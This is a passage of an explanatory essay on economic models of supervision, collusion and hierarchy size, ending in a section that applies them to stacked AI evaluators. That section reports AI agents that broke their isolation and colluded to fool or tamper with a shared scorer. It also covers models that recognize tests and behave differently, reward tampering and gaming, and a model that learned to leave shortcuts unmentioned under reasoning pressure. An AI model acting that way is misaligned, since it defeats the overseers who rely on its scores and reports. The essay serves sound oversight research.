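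If the firm can fund the rewards by cutting supervisors' ordinary pay, little changes. If it can't, each person the owner doesn't check personally costs 6 instead of 5. With one layer, profit is still 15. With two layers, 20 production workers bring in 160 and cost 120, and the five supervisors cost 25, so profit is again 15. Adding more layers leaves profit at 15.

Writing b for the average reward, the gain from a new layer becomes

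(M_n/n*)(π1* − P − n*·b).

Its sign is still the same at every height. The reward makes growth less attractive, and a slightly larger one would make a single layer best. But a firm whose workers are productive enough to cover it can still grow forever. (The sums leave out any extra checking that the rewards would encourage.)

This holds only if the worker and supervisor make their deal after the supervisor has caught the worker. If they agree in advance, they do best when the worker does nothing and the supervisor shares the reward. The worker loses exactly what the supervisor gains, so together they receive 6 however little the worker does. A smaller reward would give them a joint reason to work, but it would also make it worthwhile to hide shirking.

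In an extreme case of this kind, from Tirole's 1985 paper, a supervisor samples a worker's pieces for faults and the owner sees only that the pieces arrived. No reward then gets useful information out of the supervisor. If every supervisor and subordinate in Calvo and Wellisz's firm could make such deals, only the owner's own checks would work, and the firm could have only one layer. The owner can avoid this if some measure of final output shows whether people worked, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on that measure.

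### Audits that rarely contradict each other

Datta considers a firm that judges supervisors by auditing the production workers below them. In Mookherjee's account of the example, spans can't widen indefinitely, so the firm has to grow by adding layers. The chance that an audit report from the next layer will contradict them deters supervisors from hiding what they find. As the firm grows, such contradictions become less likely, and at some size the risk no longer deters anyone.

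This limit could be strong. In a simple version, every boss audits one production worker, picked at random from all those below, and reports the result. With a span of 5, a foreman's manager picks from 25 workers. If the foreman has covered up for an idle worker, the manager has a 1 in 25 chance of picking that worker. If the manager covers up for somebody, the boss above picks from 125 workers and has a 1 in 125 chance of picking the same person.

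Suppose a worker's favours are worth 0.5 to a boss who keeps quiet, and a boss loses their whole wage if another report contradicts them. A foreman will refuse the favours only if the job pays at least 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. A manager needs 62.5, and the next boss up needs 312.5. Pay rises fivefold per level and the span is also 5, so each layer of bosses costs 2.5 per production worker. If production workers earn 5 and bring in 20, a seventh layer would reduce profit to zero, and the most profitable firm has six layers and 15,625 production workers.

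The limit on firm size is lower if people with more to lose offer bigger favours. Suppose each person offers a favour worth a tenth of what they would lose. The worker, who earns 5, still offers 0.5. But a foreman who would lose 12.5 if the manager reported the cover-up can offer the manager 1.25, so the manager's job has to pay 156, and the job above the manager's has to pay almost 9,800. The best firm now has three layers and 125 production workers, a far more believable size than most of the limits in models with honest supervisors.

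An owner could weaken this limit by arranging the overlap instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose the owner secretly picks the workers to be audited, so that bosses at neighbouring levels report on the same person one time in 25, however large the firm is. If favours are worth 0.5 at every level, every boss can earn 12.5, and all the bosses together never cost more than about 3.1 per production worker. The firm can then grow without limit again, but only if foremen and managers don't compare their lists, even though they talk every day.

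Datta writes in the abstract that collusion creates enough strain to force the firm to be of finite size, which is a stronger conclusion than the argument supports. Mookherjee calls the argument a sketch of an example, which seems more accurate.

### A second supervisor above or alongside

By contrast, according to Mookherjee, firm size has no limit in Tsumagari's model of overlapping supervision even when people can collude, because the firm grows sideways and losses can't build up from layer to layer.

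In the previous example, if two supervisors share the same five workers and each audits one at random, the second has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the worker the first is protecting. At those odds, a supervisor offered favours worth 0.5 will refuse them for a wage of 2.5, whether the firm has 50 people or 50,000.

Mishra's calculations suggest that a second supervisor helps even when the idle worker can bribe both. They assume that an offender faces a fine of 10, that all officers would take a bribe if they gained by it, and that the offender and an officer split the gains equally. A single officer will then report honestly only if the reward for honesty is at least 10.

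Suppose Mishra's second officer stands above the first, catches half of all bribe-taking, and could have the first officer fined 8. The second officer also takes bribes, so the first expects to pay a bribe of 4 half the time. The reward needed to keep the first officer honest then falls to 8. If the second officer instead works alongside the first and has a 50% chance of catching the same offender, the reward falls to 6, because an offender who may have to pay a second bribe won't pay much for the first.

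Mishra concludes that corruption tends to be lower when officers have overlapping duties than when they are arranged in a hierarchy, though the overall outcome is not always better. However, the model assumes that the two officers do not collude with each other, which two supervisors who share a shop floor could easily do.

In Xiong's model, adding a second supervisor beside the first is always worthwhile. Adding a supervisor above the first is worthwhile only if the first finds proof with a probability above k/(1 + k), or 0.44 when k is 0.8, and adding a third supervisory level never is. This limit on height is hard to rely on. The upper level costs the firm money because the firm pays it for confirming that an honest supervisor found nothing. Nobody in the model gains from hiding such a confirmation, so it isn't clear why the firm has to pay for it. And since the model has only one worker,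 the result concerns how many times to check one person's work, not how many people a firm can employ.

### Whether later models derive a size

Mookherjee thought in 2009 that collusion probably helps explain the lower productivity of large organizations and the high rents of their middle managers, but that economists still had no tractable model that derived a firm's size and structure from collusion.

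An older model, from Bac's *Corruption, supervision, and the structure of hierarchies* (1996), comes fairly close. Bac looks for the hierarchy with the fewest bribed members. Collusion between ranks, or the cost of monitoring, limits how many subordinates this hierarchy can have and may split it into separate segments. If everyone has the same incentives, there is more room for collusion between ranks in the upper part of the hierarchy than in the lower, which fits the second version of Datta's example. But an owner who cares about profit might accept some bribery in return for a larger firm, so Bac's limit on subordinates isn't a limit on profitable size.

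Later work has mostly made the single supervisor more realistic. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, let the worker pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor, and find that the owner can ignore this danger when monitoring costs little and is likely to find something. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, put two workers under one supervisor. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023) show that a supervisor's value can depend on the supervisor's bargaining power over the worker, and recommend increasing that power.

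Collusion might also keep firms small by changing what they do in-house. In an abstract that Sokol posted, Alfredo Burlando and Alberto Motta describe a contract that lets a worker choose between being an employee with a supervisor and being an independent contractor without one. Workers who choose to be contractors leave the firm with fewer people to supervise. But their model also has just one manager and one worker, so it can't show whether collusion costs a firm more as it adds layers of hierarchy.

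## Private information and the profit each level keeps

In the models so far, supervisors watch people and report on them, while the owner sets everyone's pay. In most large firms, managers also decide whom to hire, what to pay and who does which job, and they deal with people who know things the owner doesn't. A manager with that authority can keep part of what the owner pays for the work without taking a bribe or breaking any rule. If every level keeps a part, the owner's share shrinks as the firm adds levels.

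McAfee and McMillan argue in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (1995) that private information makes a hierarchy costly to run, and that the cost rises with the distance between the person who has the information and the person who decides. Production is inefficient even though everyone behaves rationally.

Their result depends on what happens to the manager when the worker's cost turns out to be high. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, describes the set-up. One worker does the job and knows what it costs. The owner deals only with a manager, who knows no more about that cost than the owner does when they sign their contract. The manager then makes a separate contract with the worker. Limited liability, which limited punishment in the supervision models, here means that the manager must never end up with a loss, however high the worker's cost is.

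### A chain of offers

This example, which is not taken from any published model, shows how the loss builds up. Suppose a job is worth 1 to the owner and costs the worker c to do. Only the worker knows c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the owner offers a price p, the worker accepts whenever c is below p, which happens with probability p. The owner keeps 1 − p when the worker accepts, so expected profit is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

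If a manager stands between the owner and the worker, the owner promises the manager q for a finished job and nothing otherwise. A manager who offers the worker p expects to earn p(q − p), so the best offer is q/2. The owner therefore expects (1 − q)q/2, which is again highest at q = 1/2 but at that point equals only 1/8. The manager then offers the worker 1/4, and the worker does the job one time in four instead of one time in two.

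With two managers, the owner offers the upper one 1/2, the upper one offers the lower one 1/4, and the lower one offers the worker 1/8. The owner's profit falls to 1/16. In general, m levels of managers leave the owner

1/2^(m+2).

Most of the loss comes from work that goes undone. Adding the first manager lowers the owner's profit by 1/8, but the manager expects to earn only 1/16, and the worker's average gain drops from 1/8 to 1/32. Economists call this the double marginalization of rents. Each buyer in the chain offers too little because a low offer saves money on the jobs that still get done.

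The same thing happens with other patterns of cost. Let F(c) be the chance that the worker's cost is below c, and let f(c) be the density of costs around c. A buyer who can't see the cost does best to act as if it were

c + F(c)/f(c),

which economists call the virtual cost. In the example this is 2c, so an owner who deals directly with the worker buys only when 2c is below 1. A manager already treats the cost as 2c, and the owner's own markup turns that into 4c. With a second manager it becomes 8c.

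### Charging the manager in advance

The loss disappears if the owner can charge the manager a fee before the work starts. Suppose the owner pays the manager the full value of 1 for a finished job. The manager offers the worker 1/2, as the owner would have done, and expects to earn 1/4. A manager who doesn't mind risk will pay up to 1/4 for that opportunity, so the owner gets 1/4 again. With more levels, each manager can offer the same price and charge the same fee to the manager below, and the owner still earns 1/4.

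However, the manager has to be able to lose money. Half the time the worker refuses, and the manager loses the 1/4 already paid. Limited liability rules out this loss, and the owner's profit drops to 1/8.

Even a small fee helps. If the manager can afford to lose 1/16, the owner can charge that much, keep the price at 1/2, and earn 3/16. This recovers half the loss with a quarter of the full fee. If the firm would be paying the manager a salary anyway, the owner can deduct the fee from it, so the manager doesn't need savings.

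A manager who could afford the fee might still dislike the risk. Mookherjee describes a 2001 model by Antoine Faure-Grimaud and David Martimort in which this dislike has a similar effect to limited liability. If the manager in the example values a gamble at its average minus its variance, the owner does best to pay about 0.75 for a finished job and charge a fee of about 0.11. This leaves the owner a profit of 0.224, slightly less than 1/4. A stronger dislike of risk would reduce the profit further.

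The owner's profit is also 1/8 even with a rich manager, if the manager talks to the worker before signing with the owner. The manager will then refuse to pay any fee when the worker's cost is too high for the job to go ahead. The owner can collect only from managers who already know that they will deliver, which amounts to paying them a lower price. Mookherjee notes this similarity between limited liability and early contact with subordinates.

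The loss also depends on secrecy about pay. An owner who could see what the manager pays the worker could tell the manager to offer 1/2, reimburse that amount, and earn 1/4 without charging a fee.

### When the loss limits the firm

A smaller profit per worker doesn't stop a firm from growing if the number of workers grows faster. With a span of s, a firm with m levels of managers has s^(m+1) workers, so total profit is

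(1/2)(s/2)^(m+1).

This grows without limit whenever the span is above 2. The threshold would change only slightly if costs weren't evenly spread. If the chance that the cost is below c is c^a, each level of managers leaves the owner a fraction (a/(1 + a))^a of the previous profit. The fraction is 0.58 when a is 1/2 and 0.44 when a is 2, and it never falls below 0.37. A span of 3 is therefore always enough to make growth profitable for these cost distributions.

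The answer changes if the owner also pays a small fixed cost of 0.01 per worker for a desk or tools, whether or not the worker accepts the job. The table uses a span of 5.

| Levels of managers | Workers | Profit per worker before the fixed cost | Total profit before the fixed cost | Total profit after the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.250 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.125 | 3.13 | 2.88 |
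| 2 | 125 | 0.063 | 7.81 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 625 | 0.031 | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 0.016 | 48.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 0.008 | 122.1 | −34.2 |

Growth stops at four levels of managers, because a fifth would bring profit per worker below 0.01. The same is true of any span of 4 or more. With a span of 3, the best firm has three levels.

Competition can have the same effect as a fixed cost. If the job is worth P instead of 1, with P no higher than 1, the owner's profit per worker is P²/2^(m+2). To cover the fixed cost of 0.01, P must be at least 0.20 in a firm without managers, 0.28 with one level of managers, 0.40 with two, and 0.80 with four. If competition among small firms lowers P to 0.25, only firms without managers can cover the fixed cost.

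McAfee and McMillan conclude that a hierarchy needs rents to function, so a firm with a long hierarchy may not be viable in a competitive industry. In their 1990 working paper, *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, they made the stronger claim that the cost of running a hierarchy limits how large a firm can become. They also found that the inefficiency varies with the elasticity of demand. The later claim about competition fits the example better, because profit in the example has no peak until the firm faces a fixed cost or a competitor.

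The example also assumes that the owner pays managers job by job. Suppose a manager has 100 workers with independent costs. The owner could pay nothing for the first 17 finished jobs and 1 for each job after that. The manager would still offer each worker 1/2, and about 50 would accept. The manager would collect about 33, pay out 25 and keep 8. The owner would get the first 17 jobs free, for a profit of 17, compared with 12.5 under the simple price. The manager would lose money less than once in 2,000 times, and the owner could forgive the loss in those cases at almost no cost.

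With 10,000 workers, the owner could take the first 2,400 jobs free, which is almost the full profit of 1/4 per worker. The loss at each level would then shrink towards the top, where managers have larger groups, and the firm's size might again have no limit. But this works only if workers' good and bad luck cancel out. If a new machine turns out to be hard to run, the costs of everyone who uses it rise together, and a manager with 100 of them is in the same position as a manager with one worker.

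### Managers who know the costs themselves

In the example, a manager who already knows the worker's cost does not reduce the owner's profit. The manager pays the worker exactly c and accepts any price above c, so the owner faces the same choice as before and still earns 1/4. The manager takes the rent that the worker would have had.

With two workers, a well-informed manager can even raise profit, though Mookherjee reports that this depends on whether the workers' contributions are substitutes or complements. If either worker could do the job, an owner who dealt with both directly could make them compete and would earn 5/12, or about 0.42. A manager who knows both workers' costs removes that competition, and the owner's profit falls to 0.38.

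Now suppose the job needs a part from each worker. When one asks for more, the job is less likely to go ahead, which hurts the other, but neither worker takes this into account. An owner who deals with them separately earns only 0.042. If the owner instead deals with a manager who knows both workers' costs, the owner's profit rises to 0.074, because the manager's income depends on the whole job and the manager therefore considers how asking for more on one part affects the other. (The published result for complements assumes a particular distribution of costs, but the effect also appears here, where costs are evenly spread.) An extra level of management therefore doesn't always reduce what the owner keeps.

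### Conditions under which nothing is lost

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, ask when an owner who leaves contracting to a manager can do as well as one who contracts with everyone directly. The Revelation Principle shows that contracting directly is always at least as good if communication is free, nobody colludes and the owner can commit to a contract. The owner can then ask everyone for their private information and do whatever the managers would have done with it.

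According to Mookherjee's summary, delegation can match this if three conditions hold. The owner must see either what the manager pays subordinates or how much of the work the manager does personally. Contracting must be top-down, with the manager signing with the owner before communicating with subordinates. And the manager must be risk-neutral and not have limited liability. Each condition is necessary except in special cases.

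In their model the manager also produces, which creates a second problem. In the earlier example, either of two people could do the job, and now one of them is the manager. Each person's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An owner who dealt with both would give the job to the one with the lower cost, as long as that cost was below 1/2.

Suppose the owner instead sells the whole job to the manager for a fixed fee. Managers then pass on too little work. For example, a manager whose own cost is 0.4 will offer the subordinate only 0.2. If the subordinate's cost is 0.3, the manager does the job personally, even though the subordinate could do it at a lower cost.

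The remedy is to pay the manager only a share of the division's profit, meaning the value of its output minus payments to subordinates. The right share is

1/[1 + F(c)/(c·f(c))],

where c is the manager's own cost. In the example the share is 1/2 whatever the manager's cost; in general it depends on a cost that the manager reports. The manager now bears only half of what the subordinate receives but all of the burden of working personally, so passing on work becomes more attractive. A manager with a cost of 0.4 now offers the subordinate exactly 0.4, and the cheaper person always does the job.

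The owner also charges the manager a fee of 1/8, which raises the owner's profit under this contract from 0.29 to 5/12, the same as under direct control.

If the job needs a part from each person, the manager can't shift work from one to the other, so the owner doesn't have to watch for that. But the manager will want to produce too much, because the manager's rent is a benefit to the manager and a cost to the owner. Mookherjee suggests that this may explain why managers like to build empires. The owner can prevent the overproduction by fixing the output and leaving only the contracts to the manager.

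### Extending the result to any number of levels

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (2001), in *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies*, extend the argument to firms with many levels and departments. Contracts first flow down the hierarchy, and each manager has to accept one before offering any to subordinates. Cost reports then flow up, with each manager combining the reports from below into a single figure for the department. Finally, the top sets a target for total output, and each manager divides the target among the departments below.

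A manager's pay rises linearly with the department's profit. The firm calculates that profit by valuing the department's output at what it is worth to the manager above and subtracting payments to the departments below. Targets also depend on cost reports from other branches, which keeps the departments coordinated.

Under the same three conditions, the owner earns as much through a hierarchy as by dealing with everybody directly. Mookherjee compares this to Calvo and Wellisz's copying argument and concludes that the size of the hierarchy has no limit. In the chain of offers, too, an owner who can charge fees earns 1/4 per worker however many levels there are, so total profit grows in proportion to the workforce.

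The result also requires a technology in which production divides into stages that match the departments and each plant has constant returns to scale, so that a single figure can describe the plant's costs. An engine plant can report its costs as one number if each engine costs the same whether the plant makes 100 or 10,000, but not if each extra engine costs more than the last.

None of this explains why an owner would want managers, since direct control does equally well. In the model in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997), a contract can cover only a limited number of contingencies, so people can't report everything they know. A manager can act on details that wouldn't fit in a report to the owner. Under similar conditions, they find that this flexibility is worth more than the control the owner gives up, whatever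 the limit on contingencies. But direct control is better in one of their examples, where the owner sees only the team's total output.

### Which condition fails first

The least realistic condition inside a firm is that managers can end up with a loss. Employees rarely owe their employer money after a bad year, and most could resign before paying. Mookherjee thinks the no-loss result fits procurement better, for example in defence and health care, because the main contractor may be a large company that can cover a loss.

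Under the chain of offers, each manager who pays a fee can collect the same fee from the managers below, so all the risk would fall on the foremen at the bottom, who have the least money. A foreman with five workers would have to pay 1.25, which equals the whole team's expected pay at 0.25 per worker.

But if only the foremen can't pay, the firm's size still has no limit. Their level halves the owner's profit to 1/8 per worker, but the managers above them can pass fees upwards, so profit stays at 1/8 however many levels the firm adds. For the loss to compound, managers at every level have to be unable or unwilling to bear it. Senior managers often have savings, and large salaries that the firm could put at risk, so limited liability is a weaker obstacle near the top.

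Top-down contracting is more likely to cause trouble there. A firm may appoint a manager before the manager has met the team, but it usually sets new targets and bonuses every year. By then the manager has talked to subordinates about next year's costs. In the example, early contact at every level halves profit at every level, even if all the managers are rich.

Costs are easier for the owner to observe, because most firms can see their own payrolls, but the owner can't tell from a payroll whether the payments are genuine. Under the half-share contract, a manager who overpays a subordinate by 0.2 loses only 0.1, and so gains if the subordinate secretly hands back more than 0.1. Mookherjee says owners will typically find it difficult to prevent these kickbacks or early contact with subordinates.

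## What plays the part of pay, effort and honesty in stacked AI evaluators

The models of supervision assume that people want money, dislike effort and may hide what they know. AI developers now face a similar problem when an AI system produces more work than people can read, or work too difficult for them to judge. A developer can have a second system judge the first and a third judge the second, which creates a stack of evaluators with people at one end. Whether the stack can grow without limit depends on which of the assumptions about people have counterparts in AI systems.

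### Training each evaluator with the help of the last

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed building such a stack one level at a time. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high ones. For many jobs nobody can write a formula for the reward, so a user rates examples of the system's behaviour, and a second system, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward from then on. This works only if the user can tell good work from bad.

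For harder jobs, they suggest recursive reward modelling. The user first trains an agent, A1, on a job simple enough to judge without help. A1 then helps the user judge the work of A2, A2 helps with A3, and so on. One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating whole novels would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user trains the helpers in the same way.

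Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only their own subordinates. The final agent corresponds to the production worker and the helpers to supervisors. But the user takes part at every level, whereas the owner in Calvo and Wellisz's model checks only the top layer. Also, the ablest people in a firm tend to rise, while the helpers are less able than the agent they help to judge, since each does a narrower job.

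The scheme therefore relies on judging work being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues concede that judging may not be easier when the answer is just yes or no, but they expect it to be if the agent must also explain its answer. They also leave open whether errors accumulate, so that a small mistake in A1 causes a larger one in A2, or whether training can dampen them. Williamson's argument about firms depended on the same question.

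### A stack that checks proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack of this kind that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built for mathematics. At the bottom, a generator writes proofs in ordinary language. A verifier lists the faults in each proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A meta-verifier checks whether those faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians scored samples of the proofs and of the verifier's analyses, and the developers used these scores as the correct answers when training the verifier and meta-verifier.

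The second level fixed a problem with the verifier's reward. If experts give a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score receives the full reward even if the faults it lists do not exist. The developers fixed this by multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. The meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

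In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults it reported were genuine. A proof counted as correct if no analysis found a genuine fault. The final system uses a single model to write and check proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the results.

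### Rewards that cost nothing to pay

In a firm, the owner pays the incentive-compatible wage out of revenue. A training reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model, and a reward of 1,000 costs the developer no more than a reward of 1. Even if rewards had to grow faster than the span at each level, the developer would have no wage bill to outgrow revenue. Rewards can also be negative, so there is no floor on punishment.

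Most of the loss from private information disappears for the same reason. A manager in a chain of offers pays the worker too little because the manager keeps the difference. An evaluator gains nothing by giving the level below a low score, unless the developer designs its reward so that it does.

What a reward depends on still affects honesty. Shao and colleagues have the generator assess its own proof, and its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A firm that used such a bonus to get foremen to admit their mistakes would have to pay for it.

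### What the evaluators cost to run

A stack does use up computing. Suppose each evaluator covers s systems on the level below, and every system costs the same to run. As with supervisors in a firm, each level is then 1/s the size of the one below, so however many levels there are, the evaluators add at most

1/(s − 1)

of the agent's own cost. That is 25% with a span of 5 and 100% with a span of 2.

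If each level's evaluators cost r times as much to run as those below, the total has a ceiling only when r is below s, and that ceiling is r/(s − r). The same condition applied to pay ratios in firms. Recursive reward modelling should keep r low, since the evaluators do narrower jobs than the systems they judge.

But the formula requires a span above 1, and DeepSeek's most thorough search for proofs has a span far below that. It starts each problem with 64 proofs and produces 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. A second level that checked every analysis 64 times would need 262,144 more runs. If it instead picked one analysis in 320 at random and checked it 64 times, it would need only a fifth as many runs as the level below, and so would each further level that worked the same way.

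When DeepSeek labels proofs automatically, it saves computing by sending the meta-verifier only analyses that report a fault. This check can catch false reports of faults, but it misses real faults that went unreported.

### Verdicts that need no looking

Software doesn't get tired, but training can still favour a verdict that requires no checking. Suppose 95% of the proofs in a training set are perfect and the rest are worthless. A verifier that gives every proof a 1 gets an average reward of 0.95 under DeepSeek's basic formula. It is like a supervisor in a well-run firm who always writes "working". If half the proofs were worthless, the verifier's average reward would be only 0.5.

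Many models lean towards acceptance. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores models on how well they judge proofs, including whether their reasons match those of experts. Two models judged more than 95% of valid proofs correctly but only 32% and 31% of invalid ones. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines both kinds of proof. Taking the reasons into account lowered the average success rate on invalid proofs by 12.3 points, so some correct rejections had been partly luck.

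A poor evaluator also harms the work. Mookherjee objected that Qian gives no reason why a supervisor's idleness should directly reduce output. In a stack, the reason is that the evaluator's scores train the level below. A verifier that accepts bad proofs trains the generator to write them. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which the developers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

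Someone therefore has to check the verdicts using cases with known answers. Experts can supply the answers for competition problems, but each one takes longer as the work gets harder. Developers can also insert an error into work known to be good and see whether the evaluator finds it.

In Rahman's model, the owner loses output whenever a worker rests on purpose, and that loss can compound from level to level. Developers of stacked AI evaluators can instead plant a fault in a copy, which leaves the original untouched, so the stack loses no output. If 5% of an evaluator's cases are planted, it needs about 5% more computing. Developers can test a meta-verifier with just as little extra computing, by adding a made-up fault to an accurate analysis.

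### How many planted faults evaluators find

Several recent experiments compare AI judges (language models that evaluate other systems' work) with checks that follow fixed rules. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tests judges on the evidence behind research claims. *EngTrace* (2025) covers engineering solutions, including some in which the researchers misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a score used to decide when a system that answers questions by querying a database should withhold its answer.

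| Where researchers planted faults | Number of faults | Caught by AI judges | Caught by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | 416 | 84% on average, 87% by majority vote | 71% |
| Evidence for research claims | 553 | 58% to 62% | 100% |
| Engineering solutions with a misstated rule | 60 | At most about a third | 0% |
| Answers from databases | 60 of each kind | 70% to 90%, depending on the kind | 100% of the kinds the rules cover |

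The results depend heavily on the type of fault. Fixed rules detect every fault they cover and no others, while judges detect some faults of almost every type.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Filtering by the database score withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had produced by itself. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers the researchers had left unchanged, so it barely separated right from wrong. Rahman's scheme motivates a supervisor because planted faults look like real ones. If they don't, an evaluator can do very well on planted faults and still miss most real ones.

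### Tests that models recognize

Random checks removed the limit on firm size because nobody could foresee them. Many tests of AI systems use invented situations, which a model may recognize as tests. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, that test works like an announced check.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could sort 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests and the rest from real use. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. All of those models had successors by the end of 2026, and the successors may do better still.

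A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks, including the control of simulated robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model acted step by step.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognized a test. They found such signs in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. Counts of what models write are probably too low because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model can recognize a test without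 mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that such counts may be unreliable.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, and the model suspected every test and no real task, testers would measure a rate of 24% when the rate on real tasks was 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may both look like tests and be easy to refuse. *SayDo* finds no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and describes a model that suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

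Developers can avoid much of the problem by checking a random sample of real work afterwards. An agent can't recognize a check that nobody has yet decided to make, which is close to what Calvo and Wellisz assumed. But a later check can't undo the damage from a disastrous email, so developers still need to test agents in invented situations for mistakes that would be too harmful to allow even once.

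### An evaluator worth corrupting

In Grobovšek's model, managers who handle more revenue can steal more. In a stack, the gain from corrupting an evaluator goes to the systems below it, and their joint gain grows with their number. With a span of five, an evaluator directly above the production agents affects five of them, while one two levels higher affects 125.

In July 2026, many agents at the AI company OpenAI took a hacking test marked by one automated scorer, which became a shared target. Some of the agents had impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. Many joined projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR, which evaluates AI systems,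 had to use what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of its analysis because the transcripts were too long and numerous for three people to read.

Higher stakes would limit the height of a stack if the cost of protecting an evaluator were proportional to the value of the work below it. Every level would then cost the same per production agent, as when the pay ratio equals the span. If protection took 1% of the value at each level, 100 levels would use up all of it. But much of the cost of securing software is fixed, because the same safeguards can protect one evaluator or thousands. So the limit is probably weak when the danger is reward tampering, Leike and colleagues' term for an agent interfering with the software that calculates its reward.

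They distinguish this from reward gaming, in which an agent finds behaviour that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. Better security doesn't prevent gaming, because the evaluator is working as built. The developer has to improve the evaluator's judgement, and each new loophole may need its own correction.

### Silence with and without an agreement

If two evaluators both fail to report a fault, they may have coordinated to hide it or made the same mistake. The written record can look the same in both cases.

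Tirole's remedy for deliberate silence is to pay the supervisor more for a finding than the worker would pay to hide it. This assumes that the supervisor stays silent in return for payment. The agents at OpenAI that risked their own results for the group received no payment for it, so a developer would have no bribe to outbid. But not all coordination involves hiding things from people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) concludes that no monitor can yet identify the decision to collude without raising many false alarms.

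Training can also produce silence without a second party. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, how often the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

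AI evaluators can make the same mistakes as the models they judge without any motive to do so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but accurate models tended to share errors even across companies. A judge that shares a model's mistakes marks them as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

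Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. A Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. The bias remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy.

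An example shows what this does to a second level of evaluation. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first missed, and 4% of faults get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of φ, the chance that the second also misses a fault that the first missed is

0.2 + 0.8φ.

With φ at 0.39, this is 51%, and about 10% of faults get past both.

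That value of φ comes from Kohli (2026), who in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measures the value of a panel of k judges as

k/[1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. Nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

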